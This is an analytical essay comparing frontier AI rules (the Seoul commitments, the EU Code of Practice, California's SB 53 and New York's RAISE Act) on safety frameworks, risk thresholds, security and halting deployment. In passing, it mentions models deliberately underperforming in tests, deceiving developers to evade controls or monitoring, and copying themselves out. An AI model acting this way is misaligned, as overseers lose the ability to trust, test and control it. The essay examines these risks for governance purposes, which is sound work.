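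In the EU, the Code defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself, and signatories promise to proceed with development or use only if the risks are acceptable. They also promise lighter evaluations throughout a model's life. But the AI Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market, and the Code requires the full risk assessment and the report to the AI Office before a model is placed there. A company that never markets a model therefore never faces those deadlines. So although the EU covers more kinds of risk, the states seem to have firmer rules for powerful models that companies keep internal.

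### Open-weight models

None of the four texts gives a blanket exemption to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The Seoul signatories mentioned only the security of unreleased weights, but their promises about thresholds and mitigations apply to any frontier model, however they release it.

The AI Act exempts some open-source models from its ordinary documentation duties, but not those that pose systemic risk. Under the Code, the developer of an open-source model with systemic risk must assess and mitigate its risks like any other signatory. The Code's security requirements end once the model's weights are public, because the weights no longer need protection from theft. The requirements also do not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, so this exemption will cover more models with closed weights as open-weight models improve.

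In the state laws, "deploy" includes making a model available for modification or copying, which covers an open-weight release. Their exclusion for public information also treats open models differently than the Code does. A developer can rely on the exclusion only if the dangerous information its model gives out is already available from a source other than a foundation model, so a textbook would count but a rival's open-weight model would not.

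### Three hypothetical developers

Developer A has $2 billion in annual revenue, sells its models in Europe and the United States, and operates in both California and New York. It did not sign the Seoul commitments. It trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning:

8 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^25 = 1.2 × 10^26

The base model alone is at eight times the EU threshold, so A must notify the AI Office and meet the Act's systemic-risk duties, through the Code or by other means. The model passes the state threshold only because the two state laws count reinforcement learning, and it passes halfway through that stage. If A planned to use the full amount of compute from the start, it was already a frontier developer when training began.

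A's revenue makes it a large developer, so California requires it to write, publish and comply with a framework, and to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases the model. New York will require the same from January 2027, and will also require A to register with the state. If A had used only 1 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would have been 9 × 10^25 and neither state law would have applied to this model.

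Developer B has trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations but had revenue of only $100 million last year, which is quite possible for a company that pays for chips with investors' money. It sells in Europe, operates in California and New York, and did not sign the Seoul commitments. B is a frontier developer but not a large one under California's rules, and will be under New York's from January. It must publish basic facts about its model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not need a framework.

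In the EU, B has the same duties under the Act as A, because the test does not depend on revenue. If B signs the Code and is small enough, it may submit a less detailed report. In the states, B will become a large frontier developer in January if its revenue passes $500 million this year. If a large technology group takes control of B, the group's revenue will count too.

Developer C signed the Seoul commitments and has a frontier model, but it trains, runs and sells its models only in Asia. The commitments are not legally binding. The AI Act does not apply because C places nothing on the EU market, and the RAISE Act does not apply because no part of the model's development or operation takes place in New York. SB 53 has no clause on geography, so its reach is less clear, but California would probably struggle to enforce it against a company with no connection to the state.

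The RAISE Act could apply to C even if C sold nothing in New York. It would apply if C rented a data centre there to train its next model with more than 10^26 operations. It could also apply if C released an open-weight model, since anyone in New York could download and run it.

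## What must a safety framework contain?

The Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all center on a written safety framework. CSIS compared nine texts and found four duties in all of them: writing a framework, publishing it, assessing risks and mitigating them. But the rules differ in what the framework must contain and how much they leave to the company.

In the text that AGORA reproduces, the Seoul signatories promised a framework "focused on severe risks" but did not list its contents, so readers have to infer them from the numbered paragraphs. The Code and the state laws do list contents, and the table compares those lists with the Seoul paragraphs on assessment, mitigation, improvement and accountability.

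| Seoul commitments | The Code | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Describe how the company assesses risks, and justify when it runs lighter tests | Describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, and reviews the results before release or extensive internal use |
| III. Explain how it will choose and apply mitigations, including security for unreleased weights | Describe the safety and security measures needed at each risk tier | Describe how mitigations follow from assessments, and how it secures unreleased weights |
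| V. Keep improving its methods and checking that mitigations are adequate | Forecast when its models will pass the next tier; assess the framework's adequacy every year | Describe how it uses standards and updates the framework; review the framework every year |
| VI. Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Describe who is responsible for managing risk; assess adherence every year | Describe the internal governance that ensures it carries out these processes |
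| No mention of incidents | Outline its incident procedures | Describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents |
| No mention of internal use | Cover the company's own use of its models | Describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use |

### The Code's list

Under Measure 1.1 of the *Code of Practice*, the framework must give a high-level description of everything the company does, or plans to do, to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also contain:

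- the trigger points at which the company will run lighter tests, and the reasons for choosing them
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including the systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels based on what a model can do
- the safety and security mitigations the company would need once a model reaches each tier
- forecasts of when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached
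- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, and how
- who is responsible for managing systemic risk
- how the company will update the framework

The forecasts go well beyond the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised only to monitor how close a model was to a threshold. The state laws do not require forecasts either. A forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions. Security measures can take months to build, so a company that expects to reach the next tier in a year has to start on them now.

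The Code also requires a company to finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before putting that model on the market. Since the AI Act allows two weeks for the notification, the framework is due at most six weeks after the model meets the compute threshold, or after the company learns that it will.

The framework must be "state-of-the-art", which the Code's glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice is whatever providers of these models accept as working best at the time. On a literal reading, a company that matches its competitors does not meet the state-of-the-art standard. The Seoul signatories promised only to "contribute to and take into account" best practice.

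### The Code's four-step cycle

Measure 1.2 sets out how the company must put its framework into practice. Throughout a model's life, the company runs lighter tests, often automated, at the trigger points it has chosen. A trigger might be a date, an amount of training compute, wider access for users or a new tool for the model. The company also monitors released models and keeps track of serious incidents. If any of this gives cause for concern, it must assess the risks more thoroughly or carry out a full assessment, which has four steps:

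1. **Identify.** The company lists the systemic risks its model could pose, including the four that the Code specifies, and writes scenarios for each.
2. **Analyse.** It gathers background evidence, such as research papers and records of past incidents. It also evaluates the model, maps the ways in which harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be.
3. **Judge.** It applies its acceptance criteria to each risk and to the overall risk, with a safety margin for errors in testing, later gains in capability and failing mitigations.
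4. **Mitigate.** If the risks are not acceptable, it adds safety or security measures and returns to the first step.

Suppose a company sets a trigger point for checks at every doubling of training compute, and one check shows that its new model has become much better at solving virology problems. The company starts a full assessment. In one scenario, a novice uses the model to fix mistakes while growing a pathogen. Evaluations suggest that the model would help and that its refusals are easy to get around, so the company judges the risk unacceptable. It adds a filter that blocks dangerous answers, but before it can go ahead, it has to repeat the assessment with the filter in place, including attempts to defeat it.

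The Code requires testers to try to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as people who might misuse it could, and to guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Testers need enough time, computing power and access, including access to a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing 20 business days for most risks and evaluation methods.

It is less strict about risk estimates. A company may express them as numbers, but it may also just rate the probability as "unlikely" and the impact as "high". Two companies with the same test results could therefore reach different conclusions, and an outsider might struggle to say which was wrong.

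The company must complete the full cycle before it puts a model on the market, and again if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must generally repeat the cycle at least every six months. It may skip one of these repeats if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model is similar in safety to an approved reference model.

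### The ten topics in California and New York

Section 22757.12(a) of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten topics. A large frontier developer must describe how it approaches:

- building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into its framework
- defining thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them
- applying mitigations based on those assessments
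- reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of mitigations before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the framework, including what would trigger an update
- protecting unreleased model weights from modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
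- setting up internal governance to make sure these processes happen
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

California does not require the company to repeat its assessment after adding a mitigation, or to show in its framework that the remaining risk is acceptable. SB 53 also drops SB 1047's proposed requirements to disclose testing and to have protections in place before training began, according to *California's SB 53*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American policy group.

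A company could meet some of the ten requirements by describing an approach that doesn't commit it to much. For the requirement on third parties, for instance, it might write that it consults outside experts when it considers this useful.

New York's wording makes this harder. The text published by the New York State Senate requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. "Handles" also suggests an account of what the company does, whereas "approaches" could cover a statement of general principles. In a summary of the frontier AI laws, METR (2026) also reads New York's law as requiring a more detailed framework.

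New York's law does not define the phrase, so it is unclear how much more detail the state will expect. The amended law lets the state's new office for the scheme make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the office could settle the matter. A company that operates in both states will probably write one framework to New York's standard.

The state lists contain three subjects that the Seoul commitments left out or barely touched. Standards are the least new of the three, since the Seoul signatories had promised to take them into account, but the framework must now explain how the company does so.

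Incident response is a bigger addition. Both states define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control over a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, other than in a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

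Only the last of these can occur before anyone suffers harm. To describe how it would identify such an incident, a company presumably needs a way to detect deception in ordinary use as well as in testing.

Third, the framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively". Running thousands of copies of an unreleased model to write the company's code would surely count, but a trial with a small research team might not.

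### Which safeguards do the rules prescribe?

Even the Code lets the company choose its safety mitigations. It gives examples, such as filtering training data, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages, but it requires none of them. The mitigations must be appropriate and robust enough to withstand attack, given how the company plans to release the model. An output filter might meet this requirement for a model that people can use only through the company's servers, but it would fail for an open-weight model, because anyone running the model could remove the filter.

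The Code's security rules are much more specific. Appendix 4 lists objectives together with a measure for achieving each one. Companies should, for example:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights
- encrypt the weights in transit and in storage, with at least 256-bit security as appropriate
- check at least every six months which people and software have access to them
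- run background checks on staff who could obtain access
- isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves out

A company may replace any of the listed measures with another that achieves the same objective, but it has to justify the change to the AI Office. It may also phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable.

Companies must also state which attackers their security is meant to stop. At a minimum, these include insiders, both staff and AI models, and outside groups without state backing. The Code describes such a group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A company must plan for a foreign intelligence service, which could spend far more, only if it counts one among its "other expected threat actors", as the developer of a leading model probably should.

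SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to describe its mitigations and security practices, but they do not prescribe particular safeguards or set a minimum for either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. In principle, a developer could comply by accurately describing weak security and then following that description. The legislators seem to have expected publication to embarrass companies into doing better.

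The Seoul commitments fall between these two approaches. They list no security measures, but they require companies to explain how their mitigations will keep risks within the thresholds. The state laws require a company to explain only how it applies mitigations "to address the potential for catastrophic risks", which is a weaker test of whether the mitigations are enough.

### Who is responsible inside the company?

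The Code divides the internal accountability promised in paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments into four responsibilities:

| Responsibility | Who might hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing risk management | A board committee or an independent body |
| Managing the risks | Executives who run research or products |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | A chief risk officer, or another executive with no responsibility for research or products |
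| Assuring the board that it is adequate | A head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate |

Under the Code, a company that follows this arrangement is presumed to have met the requirement, though it can organise itself differently. The separation between the second and third roles matters most. A head of research who wants to launch a model should not also check whether the company has assessed it properly.

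The board must also check whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code calls for a healthy "risk culture" and suggests signs of one, such as staff reporting in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

The state laws cover all this under one topic, internal governance, and let each company choose its own structure. New York's 2025 text was stricter and required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text only requires a large developer to give the state the names of three contacts, the first of whom must be responsible for receiving official inquiries.

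California makes up for some of this outside the framework. Large developers must provide a channel through which safety staff can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The developer must send the whistleblower monthly updates and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except anyone the report accuses. The RAISE Act has no equivalent. CSIS notes that legislators removed the whistleblower protections in an early version.

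### Reviews and changes

Under the Code, a company must assess its framework within 12 months of putting a model on the market and every 12 months after that. It must do so sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or the company is failing to follow it. A serious incident, a near miss or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities could be reason enough.

The assessment has two parts. For adequacy, the company considers whether its processes suit its current models and those it expects to have over the next 12 months. For adherence, it records each time it failed to follow the framework and why. If it might fail again, it must plan how to prevent that. Each new version of the framework needs a number, a date and a changelog explaining what the company changed and why.

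California and New York also require a company to review its framework at least once a year, but not to check whether it has followed its own rules. If the company makes a "material modification", it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

This 30-day rule gives the Seoul promise to announce and explain changes legal force and a deadline. However, neither state requires the justification to be good, and companies don't need state approval for the change. The laws don't define "material" either. Removing a test for biological weapons would surely count and rewording the introduction would not, but a company that replaced one test with a cheaper one might argue either way.

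### "Write, implement, comply with"

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a large developer to write, implement and comply with a safety framework. Implementing the framework means setting up the teams, tests and procedures it describes, and complying with it means acting as it requires each time a relevant case comes up.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, which makes the company's promises enforceable. For example, no state law requires uplift trials with novices. But if a company's framework commits it to run one before every major release, skipping a trial violates SB 53, even if the model proves harmless. The law excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no similar exception for failing to follow the framework. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

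The framework's wording therefore matters. If the company had written that it "may conduct uplift trials where appropriate", skipping one would probably not be a violation. The vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found in existing frameworks would also make violations harder to prosecute. The duty to comply also gives companies a reason to promise less.

Both laws define a framework as documented technical and organisational "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a statement of good intentions should not qualify. A framework that omits one of the ten topics is not a "compliant document", and publishing it in place of a compliant one is a separate violation.

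A company can also change an inconvenient promise. The 30-day rule seems to leave a gap, because neither law specifies whether a new version takes effect on adoption or on publication. A developer might drop a test, release a model the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that the company had to comply with the framework on its website at the time.

Signatories of the Code promise to implement their frameworks too, but the legal route to enforcement is less direct. The AI Act does not mention frameworks, so the AI Office would presumably have to show that a company's failure to follow its framework also breached one of the Act's own duties, such as mitigating systemic risks. The Code makes the evidence easier to find, because signatories must record their key decisions about risk and provide this information to the AI Office on request.

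Illinois has gone furthest in checking compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, according to METR, large developers there will need a framework and an annual audit by an independent third party. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must report whether the company substantially complied, where it materially departed from the requirements, and why. The audit resembles the Code's yearly adherence assessment, except that an outsider carries it out. But it covers only whether the company followed the required processes, so a developer that followed a weak framework could still pass.

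## Who sets the risk thresholds, and how exact must they be?

A company that sets its risk thresholds high enough can follow its safety framework fully and never have to add a safeguard. The Seoul commitments, the Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all leave companies to set their own thresholds. They differ in how precise the thresholds must be, how much a company has to explain, and whether any authority could object.

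Paragraph II of the Seoul text defines a threshold as the point at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", but does not specify who decides this. A closing note in AGORA's copy adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. In a press release during the summit, the UK government said that companies would take input from governments and AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, when setting thresholds. Governments also planned to set their own thresholds.

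### What came of the governments' plan?

In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said companies would establish thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the signatories said they would work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without appropriate mitigations, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The statement lists factors to consider, such as a model's safeguards, its foreseeable misuse and how many people it reaches, but it contains no numbers.

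A shared threshold for severe risk would have let outsiders compare it with each company's own threshold for intolerable risk. Before the governments met in Paris, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, urged them to go ahead with the plan. Its paper *AI risk thresholds* recommended that they agree on interim thresholds, revise them at later summits and create national regulators to apply them.

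The Paris summit ended without shared thresholds. Its French hosts moved the focus from safety to the adoption of AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The programme included no follow-up with the companies that had promised at Seoul to publish frameworks by then, as the British defence think tank RUSI notes in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. The news site Transformer wrote in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* that Paris was supposed to build on the Seoul promises about thresholds but "ignored them entirely".

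The Code's drafters took international approaches into account when they chose the four risks that every signatory must assess. Two of them, weapons and loss of control, match the ministers' examples of severe risk. But a list of risks doesn't set a threshold, because it doesn't specify how capable a model must be before anyone has to act.

The later rules would have made it fairly easy to use shared thresholds. The Code's signatories may be able to rely on international standards where the two overlap. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they incorporate such standards into their frameworks. If governments had turned their thresholds into a standard, companies would have had to address it without new legislation, although the state laws would not have required them to adopt it.

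### Tiers and acceptable risk in the Code

Measure 4.1 of the *Code of Practice* has the most detailed rules on thresholds. For each systemic risk it identifies, a company must define tiers based on what a model can do. The company may also consider the model's propensities, such as a tendency to deceive, or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

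A tier such as "dangerous knowledge of biology" would be measurable only if the company tied it to a test. Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons depends on whether a model could "significantly" help people with basic technical backgrounds, so Anthropic would have to specify which test results count as significant. A tier could also be defined without a number, for example as a model completing every step of a specified task without help.

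A company must always have a risk tier that none of its models has reached, so if a new model reaches the top tier, the company has to define a higher one.

If tiers don't work well for a risk, the company may use other criteria, except for the four specified risks, which always need tiers. This could be awkward for harmful manipulation, because a model's influence on somebody's beliefs over many conversations is probably harder to score than its help with a laboratory task.

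Reaching a tier does not by itself make a risk unacceptable. The company must explain how it uses its tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why this method ensures that the risk is acceptable. This adds the second standard, for remaining risk, that the Seoul commitments did not clearly require. The AI Office receives the full explanation, but the public may see only a summary.

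The company must also judge the overall risk. Suppose it finds four risks, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and considers each one acceptable. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.99^4 ≈ 3.9%

The company might reasonably accept 1% and reject 3.9%.

Finally, the company must apply a safety margin to allow for three kinds of error. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example because users give it new tools. The tests may have understated what it can do. And the safeguards may fail, perhaps because somebody finds a way around them. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" for the risk, so one company could choose 10% and another 50%.

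In its report to the AI Office, the company must detail the margin and list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If it could not find a qualified outside evaluator, it must also account for the extra uncertainty, presumably with a wider margin.

### Thresholds in California and New York

SB 53, which AGORA also reproduces, requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for identifying whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". Such a threshold marks the point at which a company should start to worry. The Seoul companies had made a more demanding promise, to decide when a risk would be too great to tolerate.

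The state laws don't require companies to decide how likely a catastrophe would have to be before the risk became intolerable. Companies must describe how they review the "adequacy" of their mitigations before deploying a model, but neither law provides a standard of adequacy. The laws also don't require measurable thresholds or a safety margin, and having more than one tier is optional.

New York's clause on thresholds, in the text published by the New York State Senate, is almost the same as California's. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, thinks the change from "approaches" to "handles" may make no practical difference, and points out that neither law requires any specific test. New York's requirement for a description "in detail" probably matters more. A company that described how it chooses thresholds but left out the thresholds themselves would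 struggle to meet it.

New York came closer to setting its own limit in the 2025 text, which banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's Attorney General and courts would have had the final say on what was unreasonable. In her signing memorandum, Governor Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her complaint was about the bill in general, but it fits the ban well, since "unreasonable" is not an exact threshold. The legislature then removed the limit instead of making it more precise.

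The table follows the promises in paragraph II into the later rules, and adds the safety margin, which was new in the Code.

| Seoul commitments | The Code | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Set criteria for acceptable risk, including tiers | Describe thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
| Make it possible to assess a breach | Make tiers measurable | No equivalent |
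| Monitor how close a model is to a breach | Run lighter tests and forecast when a model will pass the next tier | No equivalent |
| Explain how the company decided on the thresholds | Justify the tiers and how the company uses them | Describe how the company defines them, in detail in New York |
| Give examples of intolerable situations | Write risk scenarios, and list conditions that would undermine the case for accepting a risk | No equivalent |
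| Take input from home governments, as appropriate | Describe whether and how governments influence decisions to proceed | No equivalent |
| Fit international agreements that the home government has joined | No equivalent | Describe how the framework incorporates international standards |
| No safety margin | Apply an appropriate margin | No equivalent |

The Code weakened the role of home governments in setting thresholds, and the two state laws give no government a role. Under the Code, a company can set its tiers without consulting any government, and then only has to say whether governments influence its later decisions to proceed. The AI Office sees the tiers, but it is a foreign regulator for the American companies that make up much of the industry.

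Losing the worked examples matters more in practice. A company might describe its threshold as "substantial help with a biological weapon", and readers could disagree about what that covers. They would have a much better idea if the company also had to describe an example it would find intolerable, such as a model guiding a biology student through every step of growing a pathogen. The Code's list of conditions that would undermine the company's case is fairly similar, but the company writes it for the AI Office and need not publish it in full.

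### A case with numbers

Suppose a company has signed both the Seoul commitments and the Code and is a large frontier developer in both states, and that the RAISE Act is already in force. It runs an uplift trial on a dangerous biology task. Of the novices who work without its new model, 10% succeed. Of those who use the model, 25% do:

25% ÷ 10% = 2.5

The company's framework places its next tier at a factor of 3, with a safety margin of 20%. It therefore acts at:

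3 × (1 − 0.20) = 2.4

Because 2.5 is above 2.4, the company treats the tier as reached, even though the measured result is below 3.

The Seoul commitments do not require a margin. Without one, the company could have carried on because 2.5 was below its threshold, as long as it kept monitoring how close the model was. Because its framework includes a margin, it should instead follow the processes it has set out for a breach. Its home government may have advised it on the figure of 3, but cannot use the commitments to overrule the company.

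Under the Code, the company must put in place the safeguards its framework lists for this tier, test them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before it goes ahead. If its highest tier was a factor of 3, it must define a higher one. Its report to the AI Office must include the trial results, the margin and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. If it had applied no margin, it would not have complied with the Code.

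SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the company to comply with its own framework, so it must treat the tier as reached and do what it promised for that tier. But the laws would also have allowed the company to set the tier at a factor of 10 with no margin, in which case the same model would have triggered nothing.

### Could an authority call the tier too high?

The AI Office has the best grounds for an objection. The Code requires "appropriate" tiers, which its glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The Office could argue that a factor of 3 is too high to be suitable, or that the company has failed to justify it. Signatories must give the Office their unredacted frameworks within five business days of approving them, so it can also compare tiers across companies.

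The Office could also challenge the margin. Suppose the company measured a factor of 2 for its previous model, and outside testers later got 2.8 from the same model, 1.4 times the company's result. If the new trial's result of 2.5 is too low by the same proportion, the true factor is 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5, which is over the tier even without a margin. Under the Code, companies should consider the historical accuracy of similar assessments, so the Office could reasonably say that a 20% margin was too small.

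But the Office has no official figure to compare with the company's. The Code is voluntary, so any objection would ultimately have to rest on the AI Act. The Commission's powers to request information, get access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

California's Attorney General would find it harder to challenge a bad threshold, because SB 53 refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" and sets no standard for them. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements might help in an extreme case. If a company published a claim that factors below 10 posed no catastrophic risk, while its own researchers had concluded that a factor of 3 was enough to pose one, the Attorney General could sue over the claim. A company that had chosen a bad threshold in good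 faith and on reasonable grounds would be safe from such a suit.

New York has the same ban, and its new office also has rulemaking authority that Davis Wright Tremaine describes as broad. The office could plausibly require companies to state their thresholds in measurable terms and explain them. Its power to impose a factor of 3 on all of them is more doubtful, because the act, like SB 53, is about the thresholds that a developer itself uses. From 2028, the office can recommend changes to the law in its annual report.

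### The limits of precision

The figures in this example may be less exact than they look. If each group had 100 novices, 10 would have succeeded without the model and 25 with it, a factor of 2.5. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 4.9, which is roughly the range of true factors compatible with the result. The model might barely help, or it might be far above the tier. To keep the error from chance to no more than about 20%, the company would need over 900 people in each group.

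The choice of unit also matters. If 40% of novices succeeded without the model, no model could reach a tier set at a factor of 3, because that would require a success rate of 120%. The tier would be measurable but useless. A company could avoid this by setting the tier as an increase in percentage points or by choosing a harder task. The Code's requirements for suitable tiers and rigorous tests should rule out such a mistake, but the state laws contain nothing so specific.

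Even a perfect trial would not settle what level of risk is tolerable. Suppose ten people a year try to make a dangerous pathogen, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding without the model. On average, one would succeed every 100 years. If they all used a model that tripled their chances, one would succeed about every 33 years. The number of people and their initial chance of success are invented here. The real values are very hard to know, though researchers can try to improve their estimates. But whether one success every 33 years is acceptable, given the model's benefits, is not a scientific question.

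### Should companies set their own thresholds?

The main argument for leaving thresholds to companies is that the science is immature. CFG, which wants governments to set them, concedes that AI safety lacks the kind of evidence that supports thresholds in older industries. A number that legislators chose today could be badly wrong, or depend on a test that next year's models all pass.

CFG replies that an imperfect threshold would protect the public better than waiting for certainty. It points to radiology and food safety, where experts have set interim limits by consensus when data was scarce. For AI, CFG would start with qualitative thresholds, such as a model's ability to help with biological synthesis, self-replicate or improve its own code, and combine them with a limit based on training compute. Experts could turn the qualitative thresholds into numbers later.

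This seems a good answer to the argument that governments should wait, but a weaker one to the problem of precision. "The ability to help with biological synthesis" is no more exact than many of the thresholds companies already have. CFG also compares AI with civil nuclear power and aviation, where countries agree on international thresholds and national regulators apply them. But aviation regulators can learn from a long record of accidents. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics, and waiting for one would be dangerous.

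Companies also have more expertise and can act faster. They have the models, the test results and most of the people who know how to interpret them. California's legislature mentions the value of "industry expertise" in its findings on SB 53. Even the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter worried about the AI Office's capacity. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff and said nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

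That is a real constraint, but more staff would ease it, and reviewing a company's threshold takes less expertise than inventing one. A company that can revise its thresholds in a week can lower them when it discovers a new danger, but it can also raise a threshold that its next model is about to reach. Governments can avoid the delays of legislation by letting a regulator update the figures.

The main argument against letting companies set their own thresholds is about incentives. A company earns money by releasing a model, while other people would bear most of the harm from a disaster. A cautious company also risks losing business to a rival with a higher threshold. And since deciding how much risk to tolerate is partly a value judgement, technical expertise gives companies no special right to decide for everyone else.

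Defenders of company-set thresholds can reply that publishing them holds companies accountable, because researchers, customers and journalists can compare frameworks and criticise the weakest. This works only if the thresholds are comparable. If one company uses a factor of 3 and another uses "significant help", an outsider can't tell which is stricter.

Outside audits are another possible check. In the expert survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of respondents, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce systemic risk, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. But an auditor who only checks a model against the company's own threshold would pass any model that stayed below it, even if the threshold was very lax. To address the conflict of interest, someone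 outside the company must also be able to question the threshold.

For now, the Code's approach looks like the best available. The company proposes a threshold and has to justify it, and a regulator can object without first knowing the right number. This approach depends on the AI Office being willing to reject a weak justification. Governments could make that easier by agreeing on a common way to measure uplift, using the same kind of task and enough novices of the same kind. They could do this well before they agree on how much uplift is too much.

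## What became of the promise not to develop or deploy?

In paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Withholding a model from release protects the public from the finished product, but the company can still train it further and use it internally, and thieves can still steal its weights. Stopping development addresses those dangers too, but it costs more because expensive chips may sit idle while rivals catch up. METR lists halting deployment and halting development as separate elements of company policies, and a company can adopt one without the other.

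The Code includes both the promise not to develop and the promise not to deploy. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act include neither, though New York's 2025 text of the RAISE Act had a version of the promise not to deploy.

| Text | What it forbids because of risk | Who judges the risk | Can an authority stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Developing or deploying a model whose risks stay above the company's thresholds | The company | No |
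| The Code and the AI Act | Developing, marketing or using a model with unacceptable systemic risk | The company, but the AI Office can challenge it | Yes, the Commission can request a restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The company, then the Attorney General and the courts | Yes, by court order |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Nothing, unless the company's own framework does | The company | Not under these laws |

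### The Code's rule on proceeding

Under Measure 4.2 of the *Code of Practice*, signatories "will only proceed" with developing a model, putting it on the market or using it if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. This rule applies directly to every model with systemic risk. The Seoul companies had promised to set out processes to this effect, and committed to outright refusal to develop or deploy a model only in "the extreme".

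Measure 4.2 also applies earlier than the Seoul promise. A signatory must act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, even if they are acceptable today. Suppose a company's tier for cyberattacks starts at a score of 80 on some test. Its model scores 72 and has been gaining five points a month, so it should reach 80 in less than two months. The Seoul commitments only required the company to keep monitoring how close the model was, but the Code requires it to take measures before continuing if it expects its current safeguards to be too weak for that tier.

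The same rule applies after release. If the risks become unacceptable, the signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". This is fairly simple for a model that people use through the company's servers, because the company can switch off access. With an open-weight model, the company can stop distributing the weights but can't delete the copies on other people's computers, so the decision before release is the only one that really matters.

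The measure is less clear about training. A signatory whose model poses an unacceptable risk must add mitigations and assess the model again, and some mitigations involve training, such as teaching the model to refuse certain requests. A company could therefore argue that it kept training to fix the problem. The sensible reading allows training that makes the model safer but not training that makes it more capable. However, a single run can do both, and the Code has no rule for telling the two kinds of training apart.

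### Who can overrule the company?

The signatory decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable and can release a model without the AI Office's approval. It must send the Office its report by the time the model reaches the market, so the Office may not see the reasons for releasing the model until that day. If the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it provides an interim version with its reasons for accepting the risks.

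The report must also explain how the company reached its decision and whether outsiders, including independent evaluators, influenced it. The Office can question this explanation, but usually only after the company has acted.

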